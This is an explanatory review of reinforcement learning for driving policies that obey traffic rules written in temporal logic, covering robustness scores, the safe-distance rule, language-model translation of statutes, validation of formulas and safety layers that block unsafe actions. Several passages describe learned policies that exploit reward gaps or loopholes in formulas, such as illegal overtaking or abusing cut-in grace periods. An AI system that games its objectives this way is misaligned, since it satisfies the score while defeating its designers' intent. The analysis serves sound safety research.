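# Reinforcement learning of driving policies that comply with formalized traffic rules

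## Background: traffic law, temporal logic and learned driving

A driving policy is a function that maps what an automated vehicle observes to its next action or trajectory. In reinforcement learning, a program learns this function by trial and error, usually in simulation, and a numerical reward scores each attempt. To make the policy obey traffic law, researchers first write the law in temporal logic, a formal language for stating that something holds always, eventually or until something else happens. They then build the formulas into the training or into the motion planner, the component that chooses the vehicle's trajectory for the next few seconds.

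A policy learns only what its reward measures. According to *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), the reward in Highway-env, a minimalist driving simulator, originally had two terms, one for velocity and one for collisions. A policy that does well on both drives fast and does not crash, but it may also pass other cars on the wrong side or ignore a no-overtaking sign, because neither changes the score. *Legal Decision-Making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2024) finds the same bias in current autonomous vehicles, whose planning puts safety and collision avoidance first. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) treats mobility, safety and compliance with the traffic code as separate public expectations, and notes that a vehicle can meet all three at once in most ordinary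 situations. So a policy with no knowledge of the law can look law-abiding on many roads. It will tend to break the law where an illegal move is quick and causes no harm in the simulator.

Traffic law is written for human drivers and for the courts that judge them. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) explains that its rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases on little evidence. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires enough distance to the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision in an emergency stop, but it gives no figure. Rizaldi and Althoff calculated one in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). They assumed that both vehicles brake at the same moment and equally hard, ignored reaction time for simplicity, and checked whether any gap remains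 once both have stopped. Someone must make such choices before a program can check a rule, and in present vehicles the results are often implicit in scattered pieces of software. In *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues want developers to state the rules explicitly and in one place.

### Reinforcement learning in one driving situation

Suppose the ego vehicle (the vehicle under control) is driving in the right-hand lane of a motorway with two lanes in its direction. A long truck ahead is travelling at 80 km/h. The posted limit is 130 km/h, and there is a no-overtaking sign a few hundred metres further on.

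The *state* is the description of this scene that the policy receives. In the highway-env experiment, it contains the position and speed of the ego vehicle and of the four closest vehicles in front. An *action* is a move the vehicle can make, and the experiment allows five: left, right, faster, slower, or no change. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and a *reward*, a single number. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner starts without a model of how the truck or anyone else will respond, and has to find out by acting.

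If the reward at each step is the ego vehicle's speed in units of 100 km/h, with a large deduction for a crash, staying behind the truck earns 0.8 per step. Overtaking and continuing at the limit earns 1.3, and overtaking and continuing at 160 km/h earns 1.6. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize the *discounted* sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward that continues forever adds up to 100 times itself, so the three ways of driving earn totals of about 80, 130 and 160. Because the reward doesn't take the speed limit into account, the illegal option has the highest total unless it leads to crashes.

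The *value function* V(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that the vehicle can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. It can reflect a coming traffic violation if the designer adds a penalty for passing the no-overtaking sign in the left lane. Suppose the ego vehicle is beside the truck at 100 km/h and the sign is 100 m, or 3.6 seconds, ahead. A planner that checks only the next two seconds finds no violation, but there may already be too little room either to finish overtaking or to drop back, which would make the penalty unavoidable. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, the penalty then counts at about 70 percent of its full size in the value of the current state. An accurate value function therefore gives the state a lower value before the vehicle has broken any rule. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025)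 builds its method around a very similar case.

Nobody knows the value function in advance, so *actor–critic* algorithms estimate it while they learn the policy. The actor is the policy, the critic is the estimate of V, and each is typically a neural network. Suppose the critic currently assigns 80 to following the truck and 120 to the first moment of a lane change. The actor tries the lane change and collects a reward of 0.8. The outcome is worth 0.8 + 0.99 × 120, or about 120, which is about 40 more than the critic's estimate of 80. This surplus makes the actor more likely to change lanes in similar states and raises the critic's estimate for the starting state. Training consists of thousands of such corrections. The actor's choices are close to random at first, and Huang and colleagues point out that random choices on a motorway often end with the vehicle off the road.

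### Temporal logic through driving sentences

The survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes three components of a temporal-logic formula. Propositions or predicates are basic true-or-false statements about the vehicle and its surroundings, such as "is in the same lane as" or "drives slower than 130 km/h". Boolean connectives (and, or, not, if–then) join these statements, and temporal operators specify when they must be true.

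| Operator | Symbol | Driving sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G | At all times, the ego vehicle drives slower than the limit. |
| Eventually | F | At some point, the ego vehicle reaches its destination. |
| Until | U | The ego vehicle slows down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement. |
| Next | X | If the ego vehicle brakes now, its brake lights are on at the next time step. |
| Previously | P | At the previous time step, the other car was not cutting in. |
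| Once | O | At some earlier time, another car cut in. |
| Until, with a time bound | U≤5 s | The ego vehicle slows down and comes to a stop within five seconds. |

Operators can be nested. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example G(*pedestrian on road* → (*slow down* U *pedestrian on pavement*)), which means that at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the ego vehicle slows down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement. The formula is slightly stricter than the sentence, and small differences like this are easy to miss. The standard definition of "until" requires the second event to happen, so a pedestrian who never leaves the road makes the whole formula false, however well the vehicle behaves.

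Past-time operators matter because many duties depend on what has just happened. Maierhofer and colleagues define the start of a cut-in as a moment when another car is cutting in and previously was not. They apply a time-bounded "once" operator to this condition, which gives the ego vehicle a fixed number of seconds after the cut-in starts to restore its safe distance.

Three temporal logics dominate the driving literature. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) orders events without measuring the time between them, so a formula can require a vehicle to signal before it changes lanes, but not three seconds before. LTL formulas are also defined over infinite executions. Recordings of drives are finite, so researchers either use only formulas that can be decided from a finite recording or redefine the operators for finite recordings. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) attaches intervals of real time to the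 operators, as in the last row of the table. Maierhofer and colleagues apply it to Boolean data. Their software first determines whether each predicate holds, then passes only the true-or-false results to the monitor that evaluates the formula.

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds predicates over real-valued signals, which suits driving data because positions, speeds and distances change continuously. The speed limit becomes "always, from 0 to T, v(t) < v_max", where v(t) is the speed at time t, v_max the limit and T the length of the scenario. A Boolean monitor treats 131 km/h and 180 km/h as the same violation, while an STL formula can also measure how far the speed exceeds the limit. Huang and colleagues prefer STL for this reason, and add that LTL's discrete steps make it poorly suited to evaluation during driving. MTL also has a version that yields degrees of satisfaction, so the distinction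 between it and STL is not sharp. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, objected that STL requires a time bound on every temporal operator, even for tasks with no natural deadline, and they devised a variant of LTL for finite trajectories that doesn't require these bounds. The objection has less force for traffic rules, because the length of the scenario can often serve as the bound.

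### Robustness

The degree to which a trajectory satisfies a formula is called its *robustness*, a signed number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. ρ(φ, t) denotes the robustness of formula φ from time t onwards. Li and colleagues define it recursively, starting from the innermost subformulas. The definition for STL differs only in the time bounds.

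- For a predicate f < c, where f is a measured quantity and c a constant, ρ(f < c, t) = c − f(t).
- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t).
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)).
- ρ(φ or ψ, t) = max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)).
- ρ(always φ, t) is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ in the interval that begins at t.

"Eventually" takes the maximum where "always" takes the minimum. "If φ then ψ" is shorthand for "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is max(−ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)).

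If the limit is 130 km/h and a vehicle's recorded speeds are 120, 128 and 134 km/h, the predicate "slower than 130" has margins of 10, 2 and −4. The robustness of "always within the limit" is the smallest margin, −4, and the negative sign means a violation. The robustness of "eventually within the limit" is the largest margin, 10. At exactly 130 km/h the margin is zero, so the sign alone doesn't show whether the vehicle complies.

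A car that drives at 134 km/h for an hour also scores −4, because the minimum depends only on the worst moment. This makes robustness a reasonable test of whether a violation occurred, but a poor measure of how much of the drive was illegal. It is also an awkward training signal, because an improvement at any other moment leaves the score unchanged.

The choice of units also affects which constraint is treated as tighter. Suppose a formula requires both a legal speed and a safe gap, and the vehicle has margins of 10 km/h and 5 m. The minimum is 5, so the gap is the tighter constraint. In metres per second, the same speed margin is 2.8, so speed becomes the tighter constraint. Designers therefore have to scale the margins to comparable ranges before combining them, and they choose the scaling themselves, with no basis in the law.

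Robustness is less intuitive for if–then rules, because it is the larger of two margins, one for the condition being false and one for the requirement being met. Suppose a rule says that if the gap ahead is under 50 m, the vehicle must drive slower than 100 km/h, and the ego vehicle is driving at 120 km/h. With a gap of 80 m, the condition is false by a margin of 30, so the robustness is max(30, −20) = 30, although the speed would be illegal if the rule applied. With a gap of 45 m, the robustness is max(−5, −20) = −5, which reflects the numerically smaller correction of opening the gap by 5 m rather than slowing down by 20 km/h. A policy that learns from this value may learn to comply by avoiding situations in which the rule applies. Sometimes the law intends this, and sometimes it only makes the policy overly cautious.

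### Legal sources and a short history

Most of the traffic rules that researchers have formalized come from two legal texts, the Vienna Convention and the German road traffic regulations (StVO). The Convention is widely ratified, and many countries, including Germany, base their own traffic codes on it. Rizaldi and Althoff chose it because a formalization of it would carry over to many countries. Maierhofer and colleagues found it too general to formalize easily, and combined it with the StVO, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Their safe-distance rule draws on § 4(1) StVO and Article 13(5) of the Convention. Both texts also require drivers to keep right, in § 2(2) StVO and Article 10.3, but *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), by Esterle and colleagues, pairs this duty with an exception from § 7(1) StVO for carriageways with several lanes "if traffic density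 justifies" it. National law is therefore more detailed, but results based on it hold for only one country.

Computer scientists had turned statutes into logic long before anyone applied the idea to automated vehicles. A well-known 1986 program encoded the British Nationality Act, and later work used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to handle conflicting speed limits in Dutch traffic law. Rizaldi and Althoff began the line of research that leads to learned driving. In 2015 they wrote five motorway rules and an exemption for priority vehicles in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover (a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs). They were concerned with liability, and reasoned that nobody can hold a vehicle responsible for a collision if its manufacturer can prove that it always met the rules. They showed how to derive a procedure that checks each rule against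 black-box data, and reported proving the brake-light check correct. By 2017 Rizaldi and other colleagues were using LTL for the German overtaking rules. In 2020 Esterle and colleagues published a set of LTL rules for dual carriageways, and Maierhofer and colleagues published their MTL rules and evaluated them on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

The learning methods came from robotics, where Li and colleagues used robustness itself as the reward in 2016. In their simulated trials, policies learned faster than with hand-designed rewards and satisfied the specifications by a wider margin, and a Baxter robot learned to place toast. None of the experiments involved driving. In 2025, Huang and colleagues applied robustness-based learning to traffic rules. They trained a critic on the robustness of StVO rules expressed in STL and used a conventional motion planner in place of the actor.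 In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), Manas, Keser and Knoll stress that rules often conflict in real driving, so that no trajectory can satisfy them all. Recent planners, such as the one in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), address that problem directly.

Researchers now impose formalized rules on learned driving in three main ways, and often combine them. They can block illegal actions, for example by removing them from the policy's choices before it selects one (action masking). They can shape the reward so that the policy learns to comply during training. They can also rank the rules by priority (a rulebook), so that a planner that cannot satisfy every rule violates the least important one first.

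## Writing a traffic regulation as a formula

Maierhofer and colleagues formalize a traffic rule in four steps. They first extract the rule from legal sources, including statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice. Next, they restate it in concrete natural language and specify the situations in which it applies. They then define the functions and predicates that the restated rule needs, and finally combine these into a temporal-logic formula. Lawyers can check the natural-language version without reading any logic. That version also settles most of the choices that the statute leaves open, so a mistake in it carries over into the formula.

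### The safe-distance rule, step by step

Rule R_G1 is based on § 4(1) StVO. In the translation quoted in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, the provision requires a driver behind another vehicle to keep, "as a rule", enough distance to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. The same paragraph restricts braking by the driver in front. Maierhofer and colleagues treat this duty as a separate rule, R_G2, and draw on a commentary on German traffic law for its details.

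The restated rule requires the ego vehicle to keep enough distance from the vehicles ahead in its lane to rule out a collision, even if one or several of them suddenly stop. If a cut-in makes the gap too short, a grace period of length t_c applies. This differs from the statute, whose qualification "as a rule" leaves room for any number of unnamed exceptions, while the restatement has only one. The grace period is also an addition, and the paper lists its length, 3 seconds, among the parameters that the user sets.

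The third step produces four predicates for this rule. All four use a coordinate system that follows the road and a digital map that divides the road into short pieces of lane.

- *In same lane* is true if the sets of lanes that two vehicles occupy overlap. A car astride a line therefore counts as being in both lanes.
- *In front of* is true if the other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than the ego vehicle's front bumper.
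- *Cut in* is true if the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, shares a lane with the ego vehicle, and points towards it from one side.
- *Keeps safe distance* is true if the gap between the bumpers is larger than a calculated distance, d_safe.

A vehicle that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop. The safe distance is the ego vehicle's braking distance minus the lead vehicle's, plus the distance that the ego vehicle covers before it reacts:

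d_safe = v_ego²/(2|a_ego|) − v_lead²/(2|a_lead|) + v_ego · t_d

Here a_ego and a_lead are the maximum decelerations of the two vehicles, and t_d is the ego vehicle's reaction time. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the lead vehicle at 25 m/s (90 km/h), both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.5 s. The braking distances are 56.3 m and 39.1 m, and the ego vehicle travels another 15 m before it brakes. The safe distance is 56.3 − 39.1 + 15, or about 32 m. Without the reaction time, which Rizaldi and Althoff left out in 2015, it would be 17 m. With the values that Maierhofer and colleagues used in their tests (0.3 s, 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the others), it is about 24 m, and the statute is compatible with all three distances.

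The equation compares only the points where the two vehicles come to rest. This is enough as long as the lead vehicle can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle, and Maierhofer and colleagues assume that it can brake harder. Without that assumption, the equation can accept unsafe gaps. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², while a lorry ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at only 1 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 45 m to stop and the lorry 50 m, so with no reaction time the safe distance is −5 m and any gap would pass. But if the ego vehicle started a few metres behind the lorry, it would hit it within a second.

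The fourth step puts the pieces together, with o standing for any other vehicle within sensor range:

G( *in same lane*(ego, o) ∧ *in front of*(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0, t_c]( *cut in*(o, ego) ∧ P(¬*cut in*(o, ego)) ) → *keeps safe distance*(ego, o) )

Under this formula, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from o whenever o is ahead of it in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last t_c seconds. A separate rule, R_G3, covers vehicles beyond sensor range by limiting the ego vehicle to a speed from which it can stop within its field of view.

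The formula allows more than the restatement in three ways. The restatement allows extra time only if the cut-in makes the gap too short, but the formula suspends the duty after every cut-in. During the suspension the formula requires nothing, so the ego vehicle may accelerate towards the other car, as long as the gap is safe again when the three seconds end. Because *cut in* depends on the other car's heading, a car that straightens up halfway across the line and then turns in again starts a second grace period. A human driver would rarely exploit these loopholes, but reinforcement learning may find them without anyone intending it.

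### How much of the law the formulas cover

The 2020 set contains nine rules. Besides safe distance and unnecessary braking, they cover maximum speed, obstruction of the traffic flow, stopping, driving faster than traffic to the left, U-turns and reversing, the emergency lane in congestion, and vehicles joining from a ramp. They refer to eight sections of the StVO, usually to one or two paragraphs in each, whereas the code's general rules of conduct run from § 1 to § 35. Maierhofer and colleagues also assume a motorway with no intersections and a physical barrier between directions of travel.

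*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* expresses six rules for similar roads in LTL: no passing on the right, safe lane changes, a clear speed advantage when overtaking, safe distance, no acceleration while another car overtakes, and the zipper merge, in which vehicles from an ending lane join one by one. Each formula has the form G(premise → conclusion). The researchers look for every exception in the statute and add its negation to the premise. They exclude parking, breakdowns, conduct after accidents, signalling, road signs and lane markings, poor visibility, and all rules that involve pedestrians or cyclists.

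The duty to keep right is also missing from the six formulas, although the paper analyses it at length. The basic rule is short but has several exceptions. Besides the exception for dense traffic, drivers in built-up areas may choose their lane freely, except on motorways. On roads outside towns with three lanes in one direction, they may stay in the middle lane wherever there is a vehicle in the right-hand lane, "even if only now and then". Esterle and colleagues found no traffic-density value that an automated vehicle could use, and they left the rules on lane selection and right of way to future work.

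The formalization also weakens a related duty. Section 5(4) StVO requires a driver who has overtaken to move back to the right as soon as possible. The formalized rule only forbids moving back before there is a safe distance to the vehicle behind, so a policy that overtakes once and stays in the left lane for the rest of the journey satisfies it.

Chinese motorway law is easier to write as a formula in one respect, because it specifies numbers. Ma and colleagues break four laws (speed limits, following distance, lane changing and overtaking) into seven basic violation types because the laws overlap. Overtaking, for example, includes two lane changes, each subject to the speed and distance rules. In their version, a vehicle travelling faster than 100 km/h must stay 100 m behind the one in front, and a slower vehicle 50 m. The ego vehicle in the illustration above would need 100 m instead of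 32 m, regardless of the lead car's speed. The required distance also doubles abruptly above 100 km/h, so a car with a 60 m gap has 10 m to spare at 100 km/h but is 40 m short at 101 km/h.

Other figures in the study come from traffic statistics, not the law. One that looks doubtful requires an overtaking car to be 15 m/s (54 km/h) faster than the car it passes. A car would then have to drive at 134 km/h to overtake a lorry travelling at 80 km/h. The intended unit may have been km/h.

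The main work on urban traffic is a 2022 set of intersection rules by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff. According to the 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues, it encodes right-of-way rules and traffic-light regulations in MTL. Even simple events need a definition in these rules. For example, a vehicle passes a stop line if the line is in front of it now but not at the next time step. Manas and colleagues call encoding an entire traffic code arduous and note that researchers often begin with a subset, such as motorway driving or basic intersections. A policy that complies with "the formalized rules" therefore complies with a selection of traffic rules that favours those that depend on position and speed.

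### Two rules that changed on the way to the learner

Researchers who train policies often adapt existing formulas to their data. Huang and colleagues used three rules. They took R_G1 over from the 2020 set, shortened the rule on driving faster than left-hand traffic (R_I2), and wrote a new one for no-overtaking signs (R_I6):

G( *no overtaking sign*(ego) → *in rightmost lane*(ego) )

The sign prohibits overtaking, but the formula, R_I6, prohibits driving in any lane except the rightmost, even when there is nobody to overtake. Huang and colleagues reason that drivers on a multi-lane road may leave the right-hand lane, that they must overtake on the left, and that the sign bans overtaking, so a vehicle achieves "maximum compliance" by staying on the right. This inference is safe but stricter than the sign, because a car that drives past the sign in the left lane of an empty road breaks R_I6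 without overtaking anybody. The car may well break the duty to keep right, but that is a separate offence with its own exceptions, such as dense traffic.

The substitution is convenient because R_I6 depends only on the ego vehicle's lane and the position of the sign. A formula for the actual ban would have to define overtaking, which the StVO doesn't do. Earlier work by Rizaldi and others treated overtaking as changing lanes, passing and then returning. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* instead follows German case law, which counts passing alone as overtaking. With either definition, the monitor would have to track pairs of vehicles over time.

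R_I2 changed in the other direction as well. In the 2020 version, the ego vehicle may not drive faster than a vehicle in a lane to its left, with three exceptions:

- the vehicle on the left is in a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion, and the ego vehicle is only slightly faster;
- a broad lane marking separates the two vehicles;
- the ego vehicle is on an access ramp, and the vehicle on the left is on the main carriageway in traffic that flows freely.

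Huang and colleagues keep only the exception for slow traffic, because the highD recordings contain no broad markings or ramps. Omitting the other exceptions has no effect on highD, but it would matter on a road with ramps, where § 7a(2) StVO lets vehicles in an acceleration lane drive faster than traffic on the main carriageway. The shortened rule forbids this, so a policy that had learned it might drive too slowly on the ramp when it needs speed to merge.

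The printed formula also omits the speed limit from the remaining exception. The paper's plain-language version still allows only a slightly higher speed, which the 2020 study set at less than 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) above the other vehicle's. Taken literally, the formula lets the ego vehicle pass a stationary queue on the right at 130 km/h. The omission may exist only in print, but because the formula and the prose disagree, a reader cannot tell from them which rule the policy learned.

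### Translation by language models

Formalizing rules by hand is slow and requires people who know both logic and traffic law. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, tested whether large language models could do part of the work. They collected 50 pairs of traffic rules and MTL formulas from the StVO, the Vienna Convention and earlier studies. Each model received a template of the permitted operators, a list of predicates and two worked examples, and then translated each remaining rule five times. A majority vote decided the final translation. The researchers marked a translation as correct if it had the right predicates and the same meaning as their reference formula, even if it was written differently.

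The March 2023 version of GPT-4 translated 35 of 48 rules correctly (72.91 percent) when the examples showed the reasoning step by step, and 21 (43.75 percent) when they showed only rules and formulas. The weakest model, Bloomz, reached 22.91 percent with step-by-step examples. The best configuration made no grammatical errors. Most of its errors were wrong logical connectives, including misplaced if–then arrows, and wrong predicates were the second most common. One rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads". The "and" has to become a logical "or" because no vehicle is at both at once, and only the GPT models translated it that way.

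The accuracy figures don't cover the hardest part of the task, which people did before the models saw the text. Section 3(1) StVO requires drivers to keep to a speed at which they have constant control of the vehicle. Manas and colleagues replaced such phrases with concrete terms, such as a speed below the maximum limit. A driver going 100 km/h on black ice can satisfy the replacement and still violate the law. Of the method's four steps, the models carried out the last and part of the third, after the researchers had made the legal choices.

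The reference formulas can also contain legal errors. The rule about roundabouts and crossroads requires the ego vehicle to give way to pedestrians and cyclists unless there is a traffic sign 205, and the reference formula removes this duty when the ego vehicle is at that sign. But sign 205 is the give-way sign in the StVO. A model that reproduces this formula is still scored as correct.

Later systems replace prompting with training. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, trained LLaMA 3-8B, a small open model, on pairs of English requirements and STL formulas. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for including the right basic propositions, closeness to the sentence's meaning, brevity, and resemblance to the reference formula. On two test sets of 2,000 requirements each, the system reached formula accuracies of 68.38 and 59.85 percent, compared with 55.87 and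 45.38 percent for the strongest earlier system and 47.33 and 22.62 percent for an unmodified GPT-4.

These numbers are not comparable with those of *TR2MTL*. Fang and colleagues count matching symbols automatically, so a correct formula scores lower if it uses a different notation. Their requirements also come from engineering in general rather than traffic law. Both studies used models that are several generations old by late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

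The types of error are likely to last longer. In a sample of 100 formulas from RESTL, Fang and colleagues counted 18 errors in numerical values, 15 in operators, 14 redundant parts and 6 errors in propositions. They illustrate the operator errors with a sentence that requires a signal to remain below a threshold for a period. A fine-tuned LLaMA model translated "remains" as "eventually", so a single moment below the threshold would have been enough. In another case the model dropped a condition, and a requirement to brake for obstacles while reversing became a requirement to brake for obstacles behind the car in any gear. Both formulas are grammatical, so a parser would accept them. Manas and colleagues describe their system as a tool with a human in the loop, so the correctness of its formulas depends on how well that person can check them.

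### Checking the formulas

**Review by lawyers.** Maierhofer and colleagues took legal advice and wrote plain-language versions of their rules so that lawyers could compare them with the law. Esterle and colleagues did the legal analysis themselves and left its verification by legal experts to future work. But a lawyer who approves the plain-language version has not approved the formula, which can differ from it. For example, rule R_G2 in Maierhofer and colleagues' 2020 paper defines unnecessary braking with an if–then statement: if the vehicle is decelerating, then it is braking more sharply than the situation allows. An if–then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a car that isn't decelerating counts as braking unnecessarily and violates R_G2. Replacing the "if–then" with "and" would correct the definition. The software presumably used "and", because about 95 percent of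 the recorded vehicles complied with the rule.

**Recorded traffic.** Running formulas on real drives can reveal errors like the one repaired above, since almost every car would have failed under the printed definition. Esterle and colleagues use this as a general test and treat a violation rate close to 100 percent as a probable sign of a faulty formula. A rate of zero is harder to interpret, because a rule is also satisfied when the situation it covers never occurs, which logicians call *vacuous* satisfaction. In the 2020 evaluation, every vehicle complied with the rule on forming an emergency lane, but only because the recordings contained no congestion. A version of the rule that sent drivers to the wrong side of their lanes would also have produced no violations.

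Esterle and colleagues guard against it by also calculating violations relative to the time during which a rule's premise holds. Violations of the safe lane change rule were negligible as a share of all driving time, but about one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. They also used their data to adjust the predicates step by step. This removes errors, but it risks tuning a predicate until most drivers pass, at which point it describes what drivers do instead of what the law requires.

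Some formulas cannot be tested in this way. The highD recordings contain no no-overtaking signs, and Huang and colleagues inserted one by hand in each of their scenarios. The recorded drivers never saw these signs, so their behaviour is no evidence for or against R_I6.

**Joint satisfiability.** A set of formulas can be impossible to obey even if each one is right on its own. According to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), efficiently checking a set of STL requirements for consistency is an important open problem. A tableau is a search tree. The program splits the formulas into simpler obligations, closes every branch that contains a contradiction, and declares the set satisfiable if any branch stays open.

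Traffic statutes sometimes contradict themselves. Esterle and colleagues point out that the StVO gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way but also requires it to let vehicles merge in turn where a lane ends, without making this zipper merge an exception to the right of way. They formalized the zipper merge but not the right of way, so their rule set does not contain the conflict.

A set of rules can also pass the check and still fail in particular situations. Two of the nine rules from 2020, with their published parameters, can conflict on a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane with a clear road ahead, and a single car beside it in the left lane is travelling at 60 km/h. R_I2 forbids the ego vehicle to drive faster than 60 km/h, because one slow car is neither a queue nor congestion. The rule on traffic flow (R_G4) requires a speed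 within 15 m/s of the limit, which means more than 76 km/h, so no speed satisfies both rules. The ego vehicle can avoid the conflict by moving over behind the slow car before drawing level, since R_G4 exempts vehicles that are stuck behind a slow one. A general consistency check would miss the conflict, because both rules can easily be satisfied on an empty road. Finding such cases requires checking the rules together with an assumed starting situation.

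All of these checks rely at some point on a person reading a formula and understanding what it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this ability in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. Participants saw starting positions in a simple grid version of capture the flag, each with an STL specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy the specification or some plans that satisfied it would lose. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

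On average they judged 45 percent correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing among three answers would give about 33 percent. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether the specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the errors. Familiarity with formal methods helped modestly (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 participants with the most familiarity were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

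Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they were mostly wrong about specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone reviewing a traffic rule could easily make the same mistake by imagining a sensible driver, seeing that the formula allows what the driver does, and approving the formula. A reader will find the gaps in R_G1 only by looking for bad driving that the formula allows.

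The experiment is limited evidence about traffic rules. The game was new to all participants, they lost only a small bonus for a wrong answer, and the researchers decline to apply the percentages to the validation of real robots. On the other hand, the specifications were simple. The deepest had four levels of nesting, about half as many as R_G1. Errors rose slightly with complexity, but the effect was not significant within the range tested.

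Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, and found none that had tested the claim on people other than the authors. They suggest showing reviewers several candidate formulas and asking which one is valid, which makes it harder to approve a formula by default, and placing example behaviours next to each formula. They also recommend learning from auditors and lawyers, who are trained to look for cases that break a rule. They did not test these proposals. For traffic rules, example behaviours would be easy to produce, since a simulator can generate trajectories that satisfy a formula and a lawyer can judge them without reading the logic.

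## Blocking illegal actions with a safety layer

A safety layer is a program between the learned policy and the vehicle that lets only verified actions through. Unlike a penalty in the reward, which only discourages illegal actions, it blocks them, even at the start of training when the policy still acts almost at random. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) sorts safe learning methods by the strength of their assurance. Soft constraints usually lead to a safer policy but guarantee nothing, probabilistic guarantees limit the chance of a violation, and hard guarantees always hold. Safety layers aim for probabilistic or hard guarantees.

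The safety layer checks actions during the drive, so it only has to deal with the current situation. Krasowski considers the alternative, verifying the finished policy before deployment, infeasible for driving because someone would have to identify every traffic situation that could occur, check the policy in all of them, and repeat the work after each update.

Its guarantee extends only to what it checks. In the main road experiments, this is mostly collision avoidance with a few traffic rules added.

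### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) reviews 47 studies with hard safety guarantees, 18 of them on automated driving, and groups them by how they handle unsafe actions. All the methods need a safety function φ(s, a), which is 1 if the layer has verified that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The function may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

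**Action masking** removes the unverified actions before the policy chooses. If π(a|s) is the policy's original probability for action a, the masked probability is

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / (sum of π(b|s) over all verified actions b)

Suppose the ego vehicle is behind the truck from the earlier example, and a fast car is coming up in the left lane. The policy assigns a probability of 0.5 to changing left, 0.3 to keeping its speed and 0.2 to braking. The layer cannot verify the lane change, so it sets that probability to 0. Dividing the other two by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.6 for keeping speed and 0.4 for braking. Their ratio is still 3 to 2, because the mask preserves the relative probabilities of the remaining actions.

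**Action replacement** lets the policy choose any action and replaces unsafe choices with a verified action. If the replacement is always braking, the ego vehicle in the example brakes with probability 0.7 and keeps its speed with probability 0.3, so it brakes far more often than the policy selects braking. If the layer picks a verified action at random, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, and the vehicle explores more.

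**Action projection** replaces the policy's choice with the closest verified action. This suits continuous actions such as acceleration. If the policy requests 2 m/s² and the layer can verify at most 0.5 m/s², the vehicle accelerates at 0.5 m/s². Every higher request has the same result, so during training the vehicle accelerates at the limit much more often than at values below it. Projection may be impossible with discrete manoeuvres because there is no obvious way to decide, for example, whether braking or keeping speed is closer to a lane change. One common form of projection also requires a function that turns limits on the vehicle's state into limits on its controls, and such functions are hard to find when obstacles move.

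The designs also differ in what the policy learns from an intervention. With replacement or projection, the policy may choose a lane change but the safety layer makes the vehicle brake instead. The training algorithm can attribute the resulting reward to either the chosen lane change or the executed braking. It can also deduct a penalty each time the layer intervenes. Masking discrete actions avoids this mismatch between chosen and executed actions because the vehicle always does what the policy chose. But the policy is then never trained on the consequences of a barred action.

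Krasowski and colleagues tested all three designs on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the systems safe. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, and penalizing interventions improved the results further. Neither task involves other traffic, so the ranking may not hold for driving. Replacement also needs less computation, because it only has to check the chosen action and keep one safe action ready. Masking has to check every action, which is practical if the policy chooses among a few dozen manoeuvres.

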